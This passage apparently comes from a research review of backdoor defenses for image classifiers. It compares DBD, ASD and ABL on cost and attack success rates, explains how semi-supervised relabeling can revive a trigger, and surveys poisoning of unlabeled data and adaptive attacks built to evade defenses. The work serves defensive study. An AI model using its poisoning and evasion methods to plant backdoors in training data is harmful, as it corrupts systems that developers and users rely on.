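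| Dataset | ABL | ASD | DBD, as measured | DBD, with 100 epochs of SimCLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.9 hours | 2.8 hours | 12.7 hours | 5.2 hours |
| GTSRB | 0.6 hours | 2.3 hours | 10.7 hours | 5.0 hours |
| ImageNet, 30 classes | 1.1 hours | 7.5 hours | 62.0 hours | 17.0 hours |

After this correction, DBD takes about twice as long as ASD. The difference is somewhat larger using Huang and colleagues' own estimates, which equate DBD to roughly 790 ordinary epochs. An ordinary epoch took about 35 seconds in Gao and colleagues' runs of ABL. At that rate, DBD would need about 7.7 hours on CIFAR-10, or 2.8 times as long as ASD.

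The two groups agree on how long MixMatch takes, which was 79 seconds per epoch in Gao and colleagues' tests, a little over twice as long as an ordinary epoch. But SimCLR took 30 seconds per epoch in those tests, while Huang and colleagues' estimate implies roughly 140. Differences in hardware and software could explain the gap, since SimCLR uses large batches and spends much of its time altering images.

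The time for ASD may be slightly too low. In its last stage, each epoch starts by training a copy of the model on all 50,000 images, which should take about as long as an ordinary epoch. Yet these epochs took 84 seconds, only one second longer than those in the stage before. If the timing left out most of this work, including it would add at most about 17 minutes over the 30 epochs of the last stage, and ASD would still be considerably faster than DBD.

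ABL is the fastest of the three, but the table gives the time for only one run. Full runs with all six thresholds that Gao and colleagues tried would take 5.3 hours on CIFAR-10, nearly twice as long as ASD. A defender who does not know the trigger could not tell which of the six models was safe.

Combining DBD and ASD might be faster than using either alone. Gao and colleagues added ASD's meta-split to DBD after ten epochs of the third stage, which let them shorten that stage from 190 epochs to 25. With 100 epochs of SimCLR, the whole procedure would take about an hour and a half on CIFAR-10 and need no seed images. But they used an extractor trained for 1,000 epochs, so the version with 100 epochs still needs testing.

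In Zhao and Wressnegger's tests on CIFAR-10, DBD took about 20 times as long as HARVEY, but that time included a first stage of 1,000 epochs of SimCLR. Even with a shorter first stage, DBD is still much slower than ordinary training.

### Where the groups agree

Every group found that DBD stops BadNets on ResNet-18 or a close relative, holding its success rate to about 2% or less. WaNet also failed against DBD in every test. Its success rate was at most 18.4% even on the networks where nearly every other attack succeeded. On EfficientNet-B3, however, WaNet also failed without a defense.

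When DBD fails, it tends to fail badly. In the tables above, every attack on DBD succeeded either less than 19% of the time or more than 77%. Averages hide this split. Gao and colleagues report an average attack success rate of 17.0% for DBD across six attacks on CIFAR-10, but five of those rates were below 1% and the sixth was 100%. A developer who relies on DBD therefore gets a model on which the trigger either usually fails or usually works, and which one may depend on details such as the opacity of an overlay.

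Patterns that cover the whole image are the most consistent weakness. Blended and the low-frequency attack defeated DBD in the benchmark, and Blended and the strongest optimized pattern did so in Gao and colleagues' tests. Wang, Karami and colleagues had also found that DBD failed against a faint pattern of this kind once the attacker poisoned enough images. DBD does stop Blended in some settings, so an experiment that varied only the pattern's opacity would be useful.

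The studies disagree on how much DBD lowers accuracy. Huang and colleagues and Gao and colleagues both reached 91% to 92% accuracy against the standard attacks on CIFAR-10. The benchmark's figures are much lower, so the method can work that well but does not do so reliably with other networks and settings. Both outside groups found an unusually large drop in accuracy under the sample-specific attack, 11 points for Gao and colleagues and 21 for Wu and colleagues at the same poisoning rate.

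ASD has had less outside testing. Xu and colleagues compared it with their own CLIP-guided defense, but the 2024 benchmark did not include ASD, so its low attack success rates have not had the same kind of check. The most informative new tests would use the stronger Blended overlay and the networks on which DBD failed, MobileNetV3-Large and EfficientNet-B3, neither of which Gao and colleagues tested.

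## Whether poisoned images still do harm without their labels

DBD and ASD remove the labels of suspicious images but leave any triggers in place. In a 5% dirty-label attack on CIFAR-10, most of the 2,500 poisoned images should end up in the suspicious pool, where the model predicts a label for each one and trains on its prediction. The model learns to ignore the trigger if it predicts the image's true class, but predicting the target label restores the link between trigger and label that the defender tried to remove.

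### How one guess can help or harm

Suppose the target label is "bird" and the suspicious pool contains a truck with the trigger. MixMatch sharpens the predicted probabilities by squaring and rescaling them. The table compares a model that barely responds to the trigger with one that already leans toward "bird". Both models spread the remaining probability evenly over the other eight classes.

| Model | Stage | Truck | Bird | Other eight classes |
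|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barely responds to the trigger | Prediction | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| | Sharpened guess | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Leans toward "bird" | Prediction | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| | Sharpened guess | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.00 |

On a triggered image, the model that barely responds to the trigger learns to give "bird" a probability of 0.08 instead of 0.20. But the model that favors "bird" learns to give it 0.61 instead of 0.50, even without the attacker's label.

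The tipping point is where "truck" and "bird" are equally likely, because squaring their probabilities also squares the ratio between them, which moves any unequal ratio further from 1. The leaning model makes "bird" 1.25 times as likely as "truck", and sharpening raises that to 1.56 times. If the model fitted each guess exactly before guessing again, the ratio would be about 2.4 after two rounds, 6 after three and 36 after four, giving "bird" a probability of 97%. Real training takes only a small step toward each guess and also fits the trusted labels, so the drift is slower and training on other images can reverse it.

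MixMatch partly protects against this drift by averaging its predictions over two randomly altered copies of the image. Suppose one copy contains the trigger, but a shift has pushed it out of the other. The leaning model gives the second copy 0.90 for "truck" and 0.02 for "bird". The averages over both copies are 0.65 and 0.26, which sharpen to 0.86 and 0.14. The model then trains toward "truck" on both copies, including the one with the trigger. A trigger that covers the whole image appears in both copies, so averaging doesn't correct the drift. This may be one reason why DBD has more trouble with Blended than with BadNets.

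One correct guess has little effect, but thousands of them keep the trigger from predicting the target label. In Huang and colleagues' WaNet test, DBD's first trusted pool contained 38 poisoned images with their false labels, and the other 2,462 were in the suspicious pool. If the model guesses the true class of all 2,462, and none belongs to the target class, only 1.5% of the poisoned images carry the target label. If the model guesses the target label instead, the defender has added 2,462 images that pair the trigger with that label to the 38 in the trusted pool.

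### When a backdoored model does the guessing

In *Towards Understanding How Self-training Tolerates Data Backdoor Poisoning*, Pal, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested what happens if self-training starts on the wrong side of the tipping point. In self-training, a model labels some images, trains on its own guesses, and repeats this with more images each time. They treated 10,000 CIFAR-10 images as labeled and the other 40,000 as unlabeled. They poisoned 10% of the labeled images with a BadNets trigger and trained a network on them until the attack always succeeded.

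None of the given labels were used from then on. The backdoored network predicted labels over four rounds, starting with the images it was most confident about, and a new network was then trained from scratch on those predictions.

| Images with guessed labels | Triggered images among them | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 40,000 unlabeled images, all clean | 0 | 80.06% | 0.81% |
| The 40,000 unlabeled images, 10% poisoned | 4,000 | 72.22% | 100% |
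| All 50,000, with the unlabeled part clean | 1,000 | 81.25% | 99.98% |
| All 50,000, with both parts 10% poisoned | 5,000 | 76.45% | 99.98% |

The backdoor disappeared only when none of the new network's training images contained the trigger. In the third row, only 2% of the images contained it, but training on their guessed labels still passed on the backdoor. Discarding false labels therefore doesn't remove the backdoor if a backdoored model supplies the new ones.

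Results from the defenses themselves agree with this. DBD failed when Huang and colleagues trained its extractor on the false labels. Gao and colleagues skipped ASD's first stage, so training began with two nearly random pools, and the defense collapsed at a 20% poisoning rate. ASD also failed, especially against WaNet and the label-consistent attack, when they enlarged the trusted pool too quickly. Those experiments are harder to interpret than Pal and colleagues' results because the trusted pool also contained poisoned images with false labels.

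Pal and colleagues then tried to make the predicted labels safer. Before the network predicted a label for an image in the originally labeled part, they cropped the image to half its size, enlarged it back and flipped it upside down. The network predicted the other images' labels from unaltered copies. The next table gives the number of triggered images in each group and the attack success rates for a gray patch and a colored patch. Without the alterations, all of these rates were at least 99.9%.

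| Data | Triggered, altered before guessing | Triggered, not altered | ASR, gray and colored patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1% of unlabeled images poisoned | 1,000 | 400 | 2.4%, 5.0% |
| CIFAR-10 plus 500,000 unlabeled images, 1% of them poisoned | 5,000 | 5,000 | 14.4%, 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 10% of unlabeled images poisoned | 1,000 | 4,000 | 75.0%, 50.9% |

The attack success rate rises with the share of triggered images that the network labeled without alteration. The comparison is loose because the middle row comes from a different network and dataset, but it suggests that guesses other than the target label can outweigh a smaller number of harmful guesses. This is the best support so far for the idea that DBD's unlabeled images make up for the few poisoned images in its trusted pool.

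The guesses do not have to be right to weaken the attacker's rule. A triggered truck labeled "ship" weakens it almost as well as one labeled "truck", but also makes the model worse at recognizing trucks. The networks were only about 20% accurate on images altered this heavily, so many of the new labels must have been wrong. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to between 70% and 73%, from about 82% for the backdoored network that made the first guesses.

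Changing the source of the first guesses worked better. Pal and colleagues trained an extractor with SimCLR, grouped the images into ten clusters by their features, and gave each cluster its most common label. A cluster of mostly trucks keeps the label "truck" even if a tenth of its images have false labels. Self-training from these guesses lowered the attack success rate to 0.9%, with 72% accuracy. They tested only the gray patch, but the result supports DBD's approach of learning features without labels before guessing any.

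If the first guesses are good, the choice of semi-supervised algorithm seems to matter little. Gao and colleagues replaced MixMatch in ASD with either UDA or ReMixMatch, which alter images more strongly. Across BadNets, Blended, WaNet and the label-consistent attack, the attack success rate was 1.6% to 2.8% with UDA, at most 1.4% with ReMixMatch, and 0.9% to 1.7% with MixMatch.

### Attacks on unlabeled images

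Outside backdoor defense, developers use semi-supervised learning to reduce labeling work, combining a small, carefully checked labeled set with many images that nobody has inspected. Shejwalkar, Lyu and Houmansadr (2023), in *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data*, showed that an attacker can exploit this by adding triggered images only to the unlabeled set, without knowing the labeled images or the network's architecture. Poisoning at most 0.2% of the training data, or 100 images on CIFAR-10, gave an attack success rate above 80% in 14 of 18 combinations of dataset and algorithm. Against MixMatch on CIFAR-10, with 4,000 clean labels, the rate was 96.8%.

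The attack works because the model labels the poisoned images correctly. They all show the target class, so a model trained on the clean labels gives them the target label. The trigger appears in every one of these images and is simpler than, say, the appearance of a horse, so the model gradually comes to rely on it. Shejwalkar and colleagues tracked the predicted labels during training and found that the attack success rate rose as more of the triggered images received the target label.

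They also found that dirty-label attacks failed completely in this setting. If the triggered images come from several classes, the model predicts several different labels for them and learns to ignore the trigger. To avoid this, an older attack called DeHiB distorts images from other classes so that the model predicts the target label. Against MixMatch, it succeeded 22% of the time when the attacker had the labeled data and 1% without it, because the random alterations during training disrupted the distortions.

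Two further results suggest the same mechanism. When the target was "bird" or "cat", which the FixMatch algorithm recognized only 72% and 65% of the time, fewer triggered images received the target label and the attack was weaker. Poisoning many more images also weakened the attack, because some of them then received other labels. *Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning* (Connor and Emanuele, 2022) likewise found that attacks work well if they influence the labels the model predicts for the poisoned images. Its attacks had an average success rate as high as 96.9%.

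These attacks are therefore a poor guide to a suspicious pool full of dirty-label images. When the target is "horse", a correct guess by the model helps the attacker if the triggered image shows a horse, but helps the defender if it shows a truck. The situation in DBD and ASD is closer to Shejwalkar and colleagues' failed dirty-label attacks than to their successful attack.

However, their setting was easier for the defender in one respect, because all their labeled images were clean, while a trusted pool may contain a few poisoned images with false labels. If these push the model past the tipping point, it will start to predict the target label for triggered trucks too.

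Zhao and Wressnegger trace some of DBD's relapses to triggered images that already belonged to the target class. These images are closer to the ones in Shejwalkar and colleagues' successful attack. If an attacker adds the trigger to 2,500 random CIFAR-10 images, about 250 will already belong to the target class, more than twice as many as that attack needed. If the model guesses the true class of every triggered image, the other 2,250 should cancel the effect of these 250, because the target class is then no more common among triggered images than in the whole dataset. But the defense tends to keep the labels of the 250 and discard the rest, so only the model's guesses for the other images can counter them.

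Two defenses that discard suspicious labels, DBD and ASD, have held clean-label attacks to low success rates. *Training with More Confidence* reports that against DBD on CIFAR-10, the label-consistent attack succeeded 1.9% of the time and SIG, which adds a wave pattern to the whole image, succeeded 1.5% of the time. Against ASD, the label-consistent attack succeeded at most 3.1% of the time in six settings. These results are surprising because discarding labels should help less when the labels were correct. If a triggered bird loses the label "bird", a good model predicts "bird" again, and the trigger still appears with the target label. The label-consistent attack also distorts the image, which may help the defender, since a model that misclassifies the distorted bird as a frog links the trigger to frogs instead of birds. This doesn't explain the result for SIG, which leaves the bird recognizable.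 DBD's 25,000 trusted labels, compared with 4,000 in Shejwalkar and colleagues' MixMatch test, may teach the model enough about birds that it relies less on the trigger.

### Countermeasures for unlabeled data

Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute*, designed a defense against attacks on unlabeled data that reduced the average attack success rate from 84.7% to 1.8%. It has three parts:

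- It blurs the images slightly, which removes fine, repetitive patterns.
- Early in training, it teaches the model which classes an unlabeled image does *not* belong to. A trigger can easily become a sign of one class, but ruling out all the others is harder to learn from it.
- Later, it blends unlabeled images with labeled ones and mixes their labels, with more weight on the labeled image. The trigger then appears with many different labels.

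The next table shows how the parts performed against Shejwalkar and colleagues' attack, starting from the FixMatch algorithm. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate, in percent.

| Parts used | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2 / 93.8 | 71.1 / 91.8 |
| Blurring | 92.6 / 8.9 | 59.4 / 11.2 |
| Ruling out classes | 86.4 / 1.2 | 53.1 / 0.2 |
| Blending | 93.9 / 26.7 | 70.4 / 53.8 |
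| Blurring and ruling out classes | 84.1 / 0.4 | 51.3 / 0.3 |
| All three | 93.4 / 2.5 | 65.4 / 3.2 |

Wang, Geng and colleagues write that blurring and ruling out classes cut the attack success rate from 90% to 1%, but those two parts alone lowered accuracy by 10 points on CIFAR-10 and 20 on CIFAR-100. Blending recovered most of that accuracy but slightly raised the attack success rate. On CIFAR-100, the full method was still almost six points less accurate than FixMatch alone.

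The experiments assumed a clean labeled set and a poisoning rate of 0.2%, so it is uncertain how much of this would help DBD or ASD. Blurring would probably do little against the triggers that DBD has handled worst. The low-frequency attack that defeated DBD in BackdoorBench has no sharp details to remove, and a faint Hello Kitty image is still present after a slight blur.

MixMatch blends images too, but in the blends it treats as unlabeled, the unlabeled image gets the larger weight. This blending did not stop Shejwalkar and colleagues' attack. Giving more weight to trusted images, as Wang, Geng and colleagues do, might help as long as few of those images are poisoned. Ruling out classes could also slow the drift toward the target label early in training, when ASD has only 100 seeds and its guesses are least reliable.

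### Attacks designed to defeat the defenses

The attacks in the standard tests take no account of the defense. An adaptive attack is designed by someone who knows how the defense works and tries to exploit it. DBD and ASD were both tested against adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10, with the attacker given the clean dataset and knowledge of the network's architecture.

| Test by | Aim of the attack | ASR, no defense | ASR with the defense |
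|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Make poisoned images cluster even after training without labels | 99.7% | DBD: 1.0% |
| Gao and colleagues | Make the loss on poisoned images fall no faster than on clean ones | 99.8% | ASD: 1.4%, DBD: 99.9% |
| Gao and colleagues | Make poisoned images resemble the target class in the model's features | 99.9% | ASD: 1.5% |

The attacks' targets were well chosen. Huang and colleagues' attack targets the observation about feature space that DBD depends on. Gao and colleagues' first attack, the optimized pattern from their comparison of ABL, DBD and ASD, targets ASD's meta-split. Their second is meant to make the model guess the target label for unlabeled triggered images, so that semi-supervised learning works against the defender.

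The attackers' method was too weak for their aims. In each test, the attacker trained a substitute model, fitted a trigger to it and added the trigger to the dataset. The defender then trained a different model, with different random starting weights and a changing set of labels. Both groups suggest that the attacks failed because the triggers did not have the intended effect on the defender's model. Gao and colleagues also attribute the failure to MixMatch's random alterations and the constant re-sorting of the two pools.

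A low attack success rate in these tests therefore shows that one trigger did not transfer from the substitute to the defended model. It is weak evidence that the defense would stop an attacker who tests triggers against the defense itself, which anyone with the dataset and the published code can do. Gao and colleagues came closer to this kind of attack by training the substitute with a semi-supervised loss, which is more like ASD's own, and the attack success rate stayed below 5%.

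Huang and colleagues' 1.0% is the less convincing of the two results because it reflects a poor choice of trigger more than the strength of the defense. Their attack failed even though the attacker could change the poisoned images without limit. Yet DBD has been defeated by a far more restricted pattern, which Gao and colleagues designed against ASD, and even by the ordinary Blended attack.

Each group found that its own defense survived, and the one adaptive attack that succeeded came from a rival group. Gao and colleagues had a reason to look for attacks that break DBD, but less reason to keep looking for ones that break ASD, their own defense, once their attacks on it had failed. ASD's resistance to the same pattern that defeated DBD is still encouraging, but it needs a test by someone with more interest in breaking it.

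*Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) presents attacks against filters such as spectral signatures, activation clustering and SPECTRE. The attacks make the trigger a less reliable clue during training, so the network has to combine it with the content of the picture. The poisoned images then lie close to clean ones in the network's latent space.

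With 150 mislabeled images on CIFAR-10 (0.3% of the training set), the two new attacks succeeded 76.5% and 97.5% of the time without a defense. SPECTRE found at least 96% of the poisoned images in each of six standard attacks, but only 6.9% in one of the new attacks and none in the other. Retraining on the filtered data lowered the success rates only to 69.0% and 94.8%. The attacks became easier to detect when the attacker used as many as 1,000 mislabeled images.

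Qi and colleagues did not include training-time defenses such as DBD in their main tests, and their results do not apply directly to those defenses. SPECTRE works only if poisoned images stand apart from clean ones in a backdoored network. DBD's first stage trains a network without labels and needs poisoned images not to stand apart there, so an attack that changes what a network learns from labels has no obvious advantage at that stage.

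The attacks could be more dangerous for ASD, whose meta-split may already have trouble when only 1% of the data is poisoned. With 150 images and an unreliable trigger, the copy of the model would be even less likely to learn the trigger in its single epoch. Running Qi and colleagues' attacks against ASD and counting how many of the 150 images enter the trusted pool in the last stage would test the meta-split more severely than either of Gao and colleagues' adaptive attacks.
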